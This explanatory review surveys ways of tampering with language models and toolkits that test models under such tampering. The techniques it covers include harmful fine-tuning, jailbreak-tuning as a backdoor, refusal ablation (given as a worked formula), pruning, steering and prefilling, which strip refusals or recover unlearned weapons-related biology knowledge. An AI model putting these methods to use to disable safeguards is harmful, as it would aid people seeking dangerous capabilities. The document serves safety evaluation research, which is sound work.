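# Toolkits for testing AI models under tampering, and the threats they cover

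## What model tampering is and why models are tested under it

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, takes in text and computes which word, or part of a word, should come next. It repeats this until it has written an answer. Its output depends on its weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets by training. During training, the developer runs the model on enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights in small steps to improve its predictions. After training, the weights stay the same for every user and every question. The model also has activations, the intermediate results it computes layer by layer as it processes a text, which change with every text.

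Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a much smaller set of examples, at a small fraction of the original cost. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that answers most questions and declines some. Anyone else who has the weights can use it to teach the model something different. For an open-weight model, that could be almost anybody. OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* uses the term for models whose weights people can download and run locally.

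### Refusing and not knowing

A chatbot that gives no useful answer to a question about biological weapons may know the answer and have learned to decline, or it may lack the knowledge. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) calls the first a refusal-based safeguard and the second an ignorance-based safeguard. Developers produce refusal by fine-tuning the model on examples of declining. They produce ignorance by filtering dangerous documents out of the training data or by unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model.

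A model that refuses a request still has the knowledge in its weights, so an attacker only has to remove the refusal behavior. If the model lacks the knowledge, the attacker has to find material and train the model on it, although Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, consider it unclear how much of an obstacle that is. They also describe a model that knew nothing about biological threats but could still answer questions about them when a user gave it a textbook or paper containing the answer.

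Unlearning can hide a model's knowledge without removing it, and ordinary questions will not reveal the difference. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) ask in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* whether safeguards remove dangerous capabilities or only suppress them. The answer affects what testers should measure. They should measure how often a model complies with harmful requests if its safeguard is refusal, and how many questions on the dangerous subject it answers correctly if it has supposedly forgotten that subject. A model can look safe on either measure while failing the other.

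### The definition, and two hard cases

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, define model tampering attacks as attacks that modify a model's weights or its latent (internal) activations. Hossain and colleagues adopt the same definition. Input-space attacks, by contrast, change only the text of the prompt. A jailbreak, a prompt worded to get round a model's refusals, is an input-space attack because it leaves the model itself as the developer released it. Someone who changes the weights can save the modified model and pass it on, whereas a change to the activations lasts only while the model runs with the modification in place.

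In practice, the definition covers changes to a model regardless of the reason for them. Che and colleagues call the modifications "adversarial", which suggests bad intent, but their own experiments include fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text. Hossain and colleagues also count accidental tampering, where a developer adapts a model for a harmless purpose and unintentionally weakens its refusals. *TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) uses "tampering" more narrowly, for fine-tuning alone, so a model it counts as tamper resistant may still be vulnerable to other changes.

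Prefilling is hard to classify. People who run a model on their own computer control its output as well as its input, so they can write the first words of its answer and let it continue from there. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) describes how this biases a model towards compliance without changing the prompt. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 workshop paper, treats prefilling as "training-free tampering", on the grounds that self-hosting users need far fewer resources for it than for fine-tuning. Dombrowski and colleagues classify it as an input-space attack.

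The definition supports Dombrowski and colleagues' view. The attacker leaves the weights unchanged and only supplies text, though in an unusual place, so the activations differ only as they would for any new text. Requiring access to the weights does not make an attack tampering either, since some jailbreaks also need that access to calculate a more effective prompt. Under this classification, however, a toolkit could cover every form of tampering in the strict sense and still omit one of the easiest attacks for a self-hosting user.

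Fine-tuning services are the other hard case. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model by uploading examples. The company does the training, and the customer uses the resulting model without holding its weights. Dombrowski and colleagues write that threats from modified weights apply only to open-weight models, because users of closed models cannot reach the weights. Che and colleagues disagree and list models with fine-tuning services among those at risk. Casper and colleagues note that several of the studies that showed models are vulnerable to tampering used such services.

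Che and colleagues have the stronger argument here, because the customer chooses the examples that change the weights. They cite earlier work in which a handful of examples was enough to remove the refusals from GPT-3.5, a closed model. Unlike a developer that has released its weights, a company running a service can screen the uploaded examples (though attackers have found ways to disguise them), watch how customers use the model and shut it off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) directly compares services with public weights. Safeguards can be removed in both cases, but doing so is far cheaper, and irreversible, once the weights are public.

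### Two reasons to test under tampering

One reason to test models under tampering is that people who hold the weights can change them, so a realistic test has to include this. A company that runs its own model can filter questions and answers. Someone running downloaded weights leaves the filters off, and any remaining protection is in the weights, which that person can retrain. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make this harder. They count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

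A developer also cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI returned to the previous version. It cannot recall the downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. The same would be true of a closed model if its weights leaked.

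A determined attacker will therefore use a tampered version of the model, which a test of the released version doesn't cover. In *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, Gal (2024) describes how Volkswagen cars ran cleanly in the laboratory but emitted nitrogen oxides at 40 times the US limit on the road. The cars switched modes when they were being tested. Test results for an AI model can mislead even if its developer does nothing similar, but Casper and colleagues worry that the lack of common tampering tests rewards developers for superficial safeguards that look good in evaluations.

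Developers have rarely reported such tests. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, with published results from adversarial fine-tuning before release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI reported that the fine-tuned versions did not reach its high capability thresholds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists testing for worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining, among its priorities for open-weight models.

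The second reason applies to closed models as well. A prompt test can prove that a harmful behaviour is possible and can never prove that it is absent. As *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains, a capability that a model has displayed is a lower bound: the model can do at least that much. Let h(x) be the harmfulness of a model's answer to the prompt x. A tester who tries a set S of prompts, out of the set X of all possible prompts, learns the left-hand side of

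max h(x) for x in S ≤ max h(x) for x in X

and wants to know the right-hand side. Trying everything in X is hopeless. Che and colleagues point out that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens (the words and word-parts that a model reads) than particles in the known universe. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens the count is 10^100, against a usual estimate of around 10^80 particles.

Testing models under tampering follows a principle from structural engineering, where designers make a building withstand several times the load they expect it to carry. Tampering corresponds to the excess load. If a tester can't extract dangerous knowledge even by altering the model's internals, a clever prompt seems less likely to bring it out.

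That inference is plausible but not logically guaranteed. A given set of tampering attacks could miss a weakness that some prompt would find, and Che and colleagues concede that prompts and tampering may work through different mechanisms. They test the inference by comparing the two in experiments. Tampering tests can also err in the other direction, because fine-tuning can teach a model things that no prompt would have drawn out of it, which would make a closed model look worse than it is. This second objection mostly doesn't apply to open-weight models, because attackers can fine-tune them too.

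Testing by tampering also gives only a lower bound on how badly a model could behave after modification. Testers try some kinds of modification, with some settings, for a limited time, so a different or longer attempt might produce a worse result.

### From one paper's code to a toolkit

Researchers who propose a defence usually test it themselves, with attacks and scores of their own choosing. Hossain and colleagues checked four well-known defences against six measures of safety or general ability, and no two of the four had a measure in common. The reported strengths are hard to reconcile as well. Casper and colleagues observe that defence papers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, while the best defence held out for only around several hundred training steps when other researchers attacked it. (A step normally uses several examples, so even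 the units do not match.)

Research on jailbreaks went through this earlier. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in previous papers, with little overlap between them. One setting that nobody had standardised, the number of tokens the model generates before scoring, could shift an attack's measured success by up to 30%. Their remedy was a common framework. It starts from 510 harmful behaviours; an attack method turns each one into test cases, the model answers them, and a classifier judges the answers. The result is the attack success rate:

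ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

Here x₁ to x_N are the test cases that the attack produced for behaviour y, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to test case xᵢ, and c is 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. Mazeika and colleagues fixed the answer length at 512 tokens. They checked candidate classifiers on awkward cases, such as an answer that begins by refusing and then complies. They also barred attackers and defenders from tuning their methods on the test behaviours. The first round compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences.

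*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) credits HarmBench with a clearly specified threat model and reproducible scoring. But HarmBench's attacks all go through the prompt, so Hossain and colleagues object that it cannot capture the effects of changing a model's weights. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a later toolbox for jailbreak research with twelve attack algorithms, responds to a related complaint that existing code was fragmented and often buggy.

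A toolkit for tampering needs a shared set of attacks, shared scoring, and a fixed protocol for matters such as how much training an attack may use and when it counts as a success. It also needs room for additions, since people keep finding new ways to tamper. Code written for a single paper tends to be hard to extend. Dombrowski and colleagues give the example of a 2024 codebase for attacking two tamper-resistant defences, which was built to obtain that paper's results and did not look easy to add to.

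The main tools, with one large study that preceded them, are these:

- Che and colleagues (2025) set eleven attacks, six of them tampering, against models trained to forget or to refuse.
- *SafeTuneBed* (2025), the forerunner of TamperBench, compares methods for preserving a model's safety during fine-tuning.
- The Safety Gap Toolkit (2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much more dangerous a model becomes when its safeguards are gone.
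- TamperTest (2026) tracks safety and general ability throughout a fine-tuning run, where most tests look only at the start and the end.
- TamperBench (2026) runs nine tampering attacks under one protocol and searches for effective settings for each.

Considering two recent toolkits, Casper and colleagues judged that no framework yet had threat coverage comparable to the full set of ways to tamper with a model. (Stephen Casper also co-authored TamperBench and the eleven-attack study, so this criticism comes partly from someone who has worked on such tests.) Threat coverage is how much of what a real attacker could do a toolkit tests. It includes breadth, the share of known tampering routes the toolkit tries, and depth, how hard it tests each one. A toolkit could do well on one and badly on the other, and a shortfall in either would make a model look safer than it is.

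## The known ways to tamper with a model

Some ways of tampering only undo refusals, while others can also restore removed knowledge. These other methods may uncover knowledge that unlearning left in the weights, or teach the model something it has fully lost or never learned.

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested whether unlearning removes knowledge from a model or only hides it. They count unlearning as a failure if someone can recover much of the lost accuracy without changing the weights, or by training on text that has little to do with the removed subject, because the knowledge must then have still been in the model. They tested Zephyr-7B, which has 7 billion weights, on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that stands in for dangerous knowledge. The original model answered 64.4% of the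 questions correctly. After RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's activations on dangerous subjects and preserves them on others, it answered 29.9% correctly, compared with 25% for guessing.

### Changing the weights by training

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. The attacker runs the model on a batch of examples, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it:

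θ' = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the error, ∇L for its slope with respect to each weight, and η for the step size. The examples determine what the model learns. Training on harmful requests paired with compliant answers removes the model's refusals, and training on passages about a removed subject can restore its knowledge of that subject. Full fine-tuning needs several times as much memory as running the model, because the computer must store a slope and usually some running averages for every weight.

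LoRA avoids most of that by leaving the original weights fixed and training two small matrices beside each large one:

W' = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096, the attacker trains 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The attacker can then add the product BA to W, and the model runs like any other. The restriction does little to hinder an attacker who wants to bring out something the model already has. Łucki and colleagues used LoRA to train their RMU model on five passages from the removed subject, and its accuracy rose from 29.9% to 62.4%.

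Both kinds of fine-tuning take little computation. Che and colleagues counted forward passes, in which the model processes a batch of text, and backward passes, which calculate the slopes. They report 1 to 16 of each for their fine-tuning attacks, although their list of settings includes a few runs of 25 or 50 steps. GCG, an automated search for jailbreak prompts, took at least 5,120 forward passes. Casper and colleagues say that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost only tens of dollars.

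#### Benign fine-tuning

Benign fine-tuning trains a model on harmless data, with either method, and can accidentally weaken its refusals. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that the developer may then publish the model or offer it online, where other people can exploit the weakened refusals. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) suggests that this happens because a model learns to shift from refusing to complying on harmless requests, and the shift can carry over to harmful ones.

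Training on harmless data can also recover knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. Łucki and colleagues trained their unlearned models on ten examples from a dataset designed to exclude that material. The RMU model scored 61.6%, almost as high as after training on five passages about the subject itself, and lost less than 2 percentage points on a general knowledge test. A model unlearned with NPO, another method, recovered less, scoring 52.7%. Training on 1,000 examples restored the knowledge completely in every model they tried. The examples could not have taught the models this knowledge, so unlearning must have left it in place.

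#### Jailbreak-tuning and other languages

In jailbreak-tuning, the harmful training examples also contain a jailbreak prompt, so the model learns to comply with harmful requests when it sees that prompt. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) tested the effects of the training and the prompt separately on GPT-4. The model was most harmful when the jailbreak appeared both in training and in the later question. Training on jailbreaks changed little when the later questions left them out. The jailbreak had become a backdoor, a trigger for behaviour that otherwise stays hidden. A tester who fine-tunes a model this way but leaves the jailbreak out of the test questions could therefore conclude that the attack had failed.

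Jailbreak-tuning began as an attack on companies' fine-tuning services, where attackers mixed a small share of harmful examples into harmless data to get past screening. An attacker who has the model's weights has no screening to evade, so Hossain and colleagues use only harmful examples. They run three variants: one adds a trigger to the examples, one adds a demand for a certain style, and one adds an instruction that conflicts with refusing.

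Fine-tuning in another language takes the same compute as ordinary fine-tuning and changes the weights in the same way. A multilingual model uses largely the same weights for all its languages, so training in one can alter its behaviour in others. This matters most for defences built with English examples, which may not protect the model against harmful training in, say, Thai. Most work on restoring removed knowledge also uses English, so it is unclear whether changing the language makes restoration easier.

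#### Reinforcement learning

All the methods so far give the model text to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The attacker needs a way to score harmful behaviour but doesn't need written examples of it. This takes more computing than imitation because the model must generate new answers throughout training.

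*Bait* (2026) found harmful reinforcement learning more destructive than harmful training on examples, and cites four concurrent papers that found the same. This work concerns agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. Reinforcement learning breaks down a model's refusals while preserving its abilities, apparently because the model trains on its own answers and so is less likely to drift from its usual way of writing. An agent that keeps its abilities can carry out harmful tasks as well as describe them. Defences built for training on examples may not help, since *Token Buncher* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which reinforcement learning readily bypassed them.

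Reinforcement learning is less suited to restoring knowledge. It can strengthen an answer that the model sometimes produces, but if the model never gives the correct answer, training has no rewarded examples to reinforce.

#### Continued pretraining

If a model actually lacks the knowledge an attacker wants, the attacker can continue pretraining, the original stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, using text about the missing subject. This updates the model's weights in the same way as full fine-tuning but requires far more material, typically millions of tokens, whereas a fine-tuning attack might use a few dozen examples.

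The models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) were pretrained on data without the dangerous biology documents, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning. By contrast, Łucki and colleagues needed only ten examples to bring back most of what RMU had hidden. *DETER* (2026) measures how much training it takes to restore knowledge. It counts the tokens of medical text that a model needs to reach parity, and divides that count by the count for a model with filtered pretraining data. This ratio is easier to compare across models than a number of steps, because steps may use different amounts of text.

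Even if a model withstands training on hundreds of millions of tokens, the computing needed to overcome its resistance can be cheap. With such results in mind, Casper and colleagues estimated that thousands of training steps cost tens of dollars. Finding and cleaning that many tokens on a narrow, dangerous subject could be harder than paying for the computing.

### Changing the weights without training

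#### Refusal ablation

As a model processes text, each layer adds its result to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that refusal depends largely on one direction in the space of these numbers. Refusal ablation, or abliteration, removes that direction.

Dombrowski and colleagues describe the procedure. Someone runs the model on harmful and harmless prompts, averages the activations for each group at every layer, and subtracts the harmless average from the harmful one. Each layer yields one candidate direction. The attacker tries the candidates and keeps the one, r, whose removal leads to the fewest refusals without changing the model's responses to harmless prompts. The last step edits each weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

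W' = W − rrᵀW/‖r‖²

The term rᵀW measures how far each column of W points along r. Multiplying r by this term and dividing by the squared length of r gives the part of W that lies along r, which the formula subtracts.

Suppose the residual stream had just two numbers, with an average of (4, 5) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then r = (3, 4) and ‖r‖² = 9 + 16 = 25. Let W have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). The calculation runs:

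rᵀW = (3×2 + 4×1, 3×1 + 4×3) = (10, 15)

rrᵀW/25 has the rows (1.2, 1.8) and (1.6, 2.4)

W' has the rows (0.8, −0.8) and (−0.6, 0.6)

For the input (1, 0), the original matrix writes (2, 1) to the residual stream. This output has a nonzero component along r, because 3×2 + 4×1 = 10. The edited matrix writes (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r, because 3×0.8 + 4×(−0.6) = 0. The edited matrix writes nothing along r for any other input either. In this example, the edit removes one of two dimensions and leaves only a line. An 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model loses one of 4,096 dimensions, which helps explain why its other abilities mostly survive.

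*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* proves that removing the refusal direction r from every matrix that writes to the residual stream, and from any constants they add, has exactly the same effect as removing it from the activations while the model runs. Refusal ablation therefore fits both halves of the definition of tampering, and a toolkit that implements both versions is testing the same attack twice.

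Refusal ablation requires forward passes on a few hundred prompts and some matrix arithmetic. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests it on models with two safeguards against fine-tuning. TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance) trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, and SEAM makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general ability. On one set of harmful requests, ablation raised the share that an 8-billion-weight model answered harmfully from 2% to 73% with SEAM and from 5% to 26% with TAR. For an ordinary version of the model, the share rose from 13% to 85%.

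For those figures, Kuo and colleagues tried 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as successful if any of them worked. The SEAM model gave harmful answers to 4% of requests with a single version picked at random, and to 58% with a single version chosen using separate prompts. Their edit also differs slightly from the one above. It multiplies W by the projection on the other side, so it removes r from a layer's input instead of its output, and it changes one layer at a time.

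Ablating the refusal direction may interfere with the model's recognition of harm more than with declining in general. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The usual direction, computed from refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones, barely changed when recomputed from small random samples. But a direction computed from harmless prompts that the model refused had a similarity of only 0.39 to it. Kuo and colleagues similarly found that when an attack worked, the activations for harmful prompts had moved towards those for harmless ones. However, the model still refused some prompts whose activations had moved in the same way, so this can't be the whole explanation.

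#### Pruning and quantisation

People prune and quantise models to make them smaller and faster. Pruning sets weights to zero or removes them. *All-in-One* (2026) distinguishes unstructured pruning, which drops individual weights that seem unimportant, from structured pruning, which drops whole groups of weights. Che and colleagues use a pruning method called Wanda, which ranks each weight by its size and the size of the activations it multiplies. Wanda needs only forward passes, and their version uses 224.

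An attacker can instead look for the weights on which a safeguard depends. Łucki and colleagues scored the weights of their unlearned models by their importance to dangerous material and to general questions, then pruned those that mattered only for the dangerous material. This removed 0.9% of the RMU model's weights and raised its accuracy from 29.9% to 54.0%. RMU had apparently used these weights to disrupt the model's activations, so removing them brought knowledge back. Testing a model with ordinary compression would give little evidence of whether it can withstand this kind of search.

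Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits. *All-in-One* finds that for many common methods the rounding errors look roughly like random noise, and are larger in layers with larger weights. Quantisation can undo safeguards without targeting them. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.47, and the compressed format allows only multiples of 0.25, both values round to 0.5 and the change is lost. Unlearning methods that preserve general ability tend to change weights only slightly, so rounding can erase their effect. Che and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found unlearning can be brittle under quantisation, and Casper and colleagues list quantisation among the changes that can impair safety.

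Pruning and quantisation cannot add knowledge to a model. They require almost no resources, and people who run models on home computers often use quantised copies, so quantisation could disable a safeguard even when nobody intends an attack.

#### Merging

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them. It needs no training data and little computing. *Plato's Form* (2026) explains that models fine-tuned from the same starting point often stay in a shared region of low error, so their average still works. The same arithmetic can move a change from one model to another:

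Δ = θ_B − θ_A, then θ_D ≈ θ_C + Δ

The difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original model's weights captures what the fine-tuning did. Adding this difference to another model's weights changes that model in roughly the same way, while subtracting it can suppress the ability that the fine-tuning taught.

An attacker can merge a safe model with one that no longer refuses harmful requests, and someone combining two popular models for better performance can do the same by accident. Merging can also add knowledge that only the other model had. The models normally need the same architecture, and they usually share a base model.

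#### Model editing

Model editing rewrites individual facts. ROME, a method from 2022, treats a weight matrix W as a kind of lookup table, where the activations k for a subject retrieve a fact v, so that Wk = v. It makes a small change to W so that k retrieves a different fact, while the facts retrieved for other subjects stay the same. MEMIT extended this to thousands of facts at once by spreading the changes over several layers.

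Newer work often uses fine-tuning for the same purpose, and much of it concerns defence. Casper and colleagues describe proposals to give a model false beliefs about hazardous procedures, so that any instructions it gave for them would not work. They report that fine-tuning and direct edits have the same difficulties: the new belief may not hold when the model is asked about it in a different way, changing one fact affects related ones, and the methods scale poorly.

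These weaknesses limit editing as an attack too. An attacker must already know a fact to write it in, so editing their own copy to restore knowledge is nearly pointless. Editing is more useful for planting falsehoods in a model that other people will download, or perhaps for reversing a defence that relies on false beliefs.

### Changing activations while the model runs

A model converts each token of a prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that the first layer can process. Ordinary prompts can produce only the embeddings in the model's vocabulary, perhaps 100,000 of them. Someone running the model can bypass the vocabulary and search for other embeddings. This search produces optimised embeddings. It uses gradients, as training does, but adjusts the embeddings and leaves the weights unchanged.

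Latent perturbation is like embedding perturbation but acts deeper in the model. Che and colleagues add an optimised disturbance to the activations at the fifth layer. As with embeddings, they limit its size and require one disturbance to work across all the test questions. Each search took 600 forward and 600 backward passes, which is more than their fine-tuning took but far fewer forward passes than GCG took.

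Requiring a single disturbance for all the questions made sense, because one tailored to a single question could simply push the model towards option B, raising the score without showing that the model knew the answer. A universal disturbance can't be fitted to each answer, but it may still exploit the test's format. *Deep Ignorance* found latent attacks "surprisingly effective" against its filtered models on multiple-choice questions, but not in a version where the model completes a statement. Those models had seen very little of the dangerous material, so the attack probably worked partly by exploiting the multiple-choice format. Both routes can uncover hidden knowledge, but a higher multiple-choice score is weak evidence that they did.

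Activation steering adds a fixed direction to the activations, or removes one, at each step of the model's answer. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) writes the two operations as:

h' = h + αr̂ (adding)

h' = h − (r̂ᵀh)r̂ (removing)

Here h is the activation, r̂ is the direction r scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength. With r = (3, 4), r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). Removing this direction from the activation (2, 1) subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), as in the refusal-ablation example. Finding a direction usually takes forward passes over two contrasting sets of prompts, and applying it adds almost no computation when the model runs.

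Steering can uncover knowledge as well as suppress refusals. Łucki and colleagues compared the unlearned and original models to find a direction for the unlearning at each layer, then removed those directions during the test. The RMU model scored 64.7%, slightly above the original's 64.4%, with its weights unchanged. Removing a single direction throughout the model gave 54.2%. The NPO model reached only 45.1%, so some unlearning methods depend less on a few directions. An attacker may not have the original model needed for the comparison, but Łucki and colleagues also developed a version that works without it.

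### System prompts and prefilled answers

A system prompt contains standing instructions that come before the user's first message. On a hosted service, the company controls at least part of it, but people who run a model themselves can replace all of it with instructions to ignore the safeguards. Like prefilling, this changes only text, so strictly speaking it is an input-space attack.

Both routes are borderline cases of tampering because they require the same control over the model and take even fewer resources. Kuo and colleagues count prefilling among the threats from open weights and expect attackers to try it before fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* combines prefilling with malicious system prompts and reports substantial increases in harmful answers from models with safeguards meant to resist fine-tuning.

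System prompts and prefills vary in strength as attacks. A simple, fixed prefill raised harmful answers from 15% to 30% in Kuo and colleagues' ordinary 1-billion-weight model, but only from 13% to 20% in the 8-billion-weight one. They did not optimise the wording, so an attacker who did might get more harmful answers. A system prompt or prefill cannot restore knowledge missing from the weights, but it could supply the missing information itself.

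### How finely to divide the routes

The number of tampering routes depends on how you group them. Refusal ablation, a ROME edit and the smallest possible LoRA update could reasonably count as one route mathematically, because each adds a rank-one matrix (a single column multiplied by a single row) to W. They are different routes for a tester, because refusal ablation needs contrasting prompts, a ROME edit needs a fact to insert, and a LoRA update needs a training run.

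How attacks are divided into routes affects any claim about coverage, because a toolkit looks broader when variants of fine-tuning are counted separately than when they are grouped together. Hossain and colleagues' nine attacks count as nine routes if every variant is separate. They count as six if the three kinds of jailbreak-tuning form one route and benign fine-tuning forms another, with or without LoRA. They count as two if all training is a single route.

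The table lists two routes separately when they require different things from the attacker or change the model differently, since a defence against one might then miss the other. Full fine-tuning and LoRA are separate because they affected Che and colleagues' models quite differently. "Uncovers" means a route can bring out knowledge still in the weights, and "teaches" means it can add knowledge the model lacks.

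| Route | What changes | What the attacker needs | Effect on removed knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights, by training** | | | |
| 1. Full fine-tuning | All weights | Harmful or subject examples; most memory | Uncovers; teaches what the examples contain |
| 2. LoRA | Small added matrices | The same examples; less memory | Uncovers; teaches what the examples contain |
| 3. Benign fine-tuning | All weights or added matrices | Harmless examples | Uncovers |
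| 4. Jailbreak-tuning | All weights or added matrices | Harmful examples with a jailbreak | Mainly undoes refusals |
| 5. Fine-tuning in another language | All weights or added matrices | Harmful examples in that language | Mainly undoes refusals |
| 6. Reinforcement learning | All weights or added matrices | A reward function; more computing | Strengthens what the model can already produce |
| 7. Continued pretraining | Usually all weights | Large amounts of text on the subject | Uncovers and teaches |
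| **Weights, without training** | | | |
| 8. Refusal ablation | Matrices that write to or read from the residual stream | Two sets of prompts | Mainly undoes refusals |
| 9. Pruning | Selected weights, removed | A way to rank weights | Uncovers, if well aimed |
| 10. Quantisation | Precision of the weights | Standard software | Sometimes uncovers |
| 11. Merging | Weights, combined with another model's | A compatible second model | Adds what the other model holds |
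| 12. Model editing | A few matrices | The fact to insert | Adds single facts the attacker already has |
| **Activations, while the model runs** | | | |
| 13. Optimised embeddings | Input to the first layer | A search using slopes | Uncovers |
| 14. Latent perturbation | Activations at a deeper layer | A search using slopes | Uncovers |
| 15. Activation steering | Activations along a chosen direction | Contrasting prompts or models | Uncovers |
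| **Borderline: text only** | | | |
| A. Malicious system prompt | Standing instructions | Control of the whole prompt | None, unless the text supplies it |
| B. Prefilled answer | Start of the answer | Control of the output | None, unless the text supplies it |

Refusal ablation counts once, under weights, even when someone performs it on the activations. Casper and colleagues also list backdoor insertion and distillation. Backdoors have no row of their own because an attacker usually installs them by one of the training routes. Distillation trains a second model to imitate the first. The second model can lack the original's safeguards, but distillation falls outside the definition of tampering because it leaves the original unchanged.

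Attackers can also combine routes. Fifteen routes make 105 pairs, not counting different orders or a third step. When Kuo and colleagues tested a 3-billion-weight model with the SEAM safeguard, prefilling alone produced harmful answers to 20% of requests, refusal ablation alone to 41%, and the two together to 80%.

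## An eleven-attack study of hidden capabilities

Łucki and colleagues showed that unlearning can leave dangerous knowledge in a model's weights. In a 2025 study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Che and colleagues tested more unlearning methods and many more attacks. They also asked whether testers could use tampering to predict how well a model would resist prompts that nobody has tried yet. They ran eleven attacks on each of 65 models, for a total of 715 results.

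### The models and the attacks

All 65 models started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 8 billion weights. Che and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to remove its knowledge of biology that could help someone build a weapon. Each method trained the model on 1,600 passages about that subject and up to 1,600 encyclopedia passages meant to preserve its other knowledge. The researchers saved a copy at eight evenly spaced points in each training run, which produced 64 models ranging from lightly changed to thoroughly unlearned. The 65th is a version of TAR that its developers had released.

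The eight methods hide or damage knowledge in different ways:

- GradDiff trains the model to predict the dangerous passages badly and the others well.
- RMU disrupts the activations on dangerous text and preserves them elsewhere.
- RMU+LAT does the same while an adversary disturbs the activations during training.
- RepNoise pushes the activations for harmful text towards random noise.
- Representation rerouting (RR) moves those activations in directions unrelated to the original ones.
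- ELM trains the model to write like someone who doesn't know the subject.
- TAR trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks.
- PB&J, which the final version of the paper calls K-FADE, looks for directions in the activations that matter for the dangerous subject and little else, and removes them.

Five of the attacks change only the prompt. GCG and AutoPrompt use the model's gradients to search for effective strings of tokens, while BEAST searches without gradients, using the probabilities the model assigns to the text. PAIR uses a second language model to suggest additions to the prompt and improve them based on the results. The fifth attack is a prompt the researchers wrote by hand. They also tried translated prompts and prompts packed with many examples, but dropped both because they consistently failed.

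The other six are tampering attacks: embedding perturbation, latent perturbation, pruning, benign fine-tuning with LoRA, fine-tuning on biology text with LoRA, and full fine-tuning on biology text. Every attack, including the prompts, had to work on all the test questions at once. Che and colleagues measured success as the rise in accuracy on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP.

### The unlearning score

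A model that has forgotten everything will do badly on WMDP-Bio, but nobody would want to use it. The unlearning score therefore subtracts any loss of general ability from the loss of dangerous knowledge:

S = ([B(M) − B(M′)] − [U(M) − U(M′)]) / [B(M) − B(guess)]

M is the original model and M′ the unlearned one. B is accuracy on WMDP-Bio, written as a fraction, and B(guess) is 0.25, the accuracy of a model that only guesses. U is general utility, an average of three tests:

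U = ¼ MMLU + ¼ AGIEval + ½ (MT-Bench/10)

MMLU and AGIEval are multiple-choice tests. MT-Bench grades written answers out of ten, and Che and colleagues gave it half the weight because it is the only one that measures whether the model can still write fluently. The original model's overall score is 0. A model scores 1 if it can only guess at the dangerous questions and has lost nothing else.

RR had the highest score. The original model got 0.70 on WMDP-Bio, 0.64 on MMLU, 0.41 on AGIEval and 0.78 on MT-Bench/10. The best RR checkpoint got 0.26, 0.61, 0.44 and 0.76. Its score works out as follows:

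U(M) = 0.64/4 + 0.41/4 + 0.78/2 = 0.6525

U(RR) = 0.61/4 + 0.44/4 + 0.76/2 = 0.6425

S(RR) = (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45 ≈ 0.96

The best TAR checkpoint forgot nearly as much biology, with 0.28 on WMDP-Bio. But it got only 0.54 on MMLU, 0.31 on AGIEval and 0.12 on MT-Bench/10:

U(TAR) = 0.54/4 + 0.31/4 + 0.12/2 = 0.2725

S(TAR) = (0.42 − 0.38) / 0.45 ≈ 0.09

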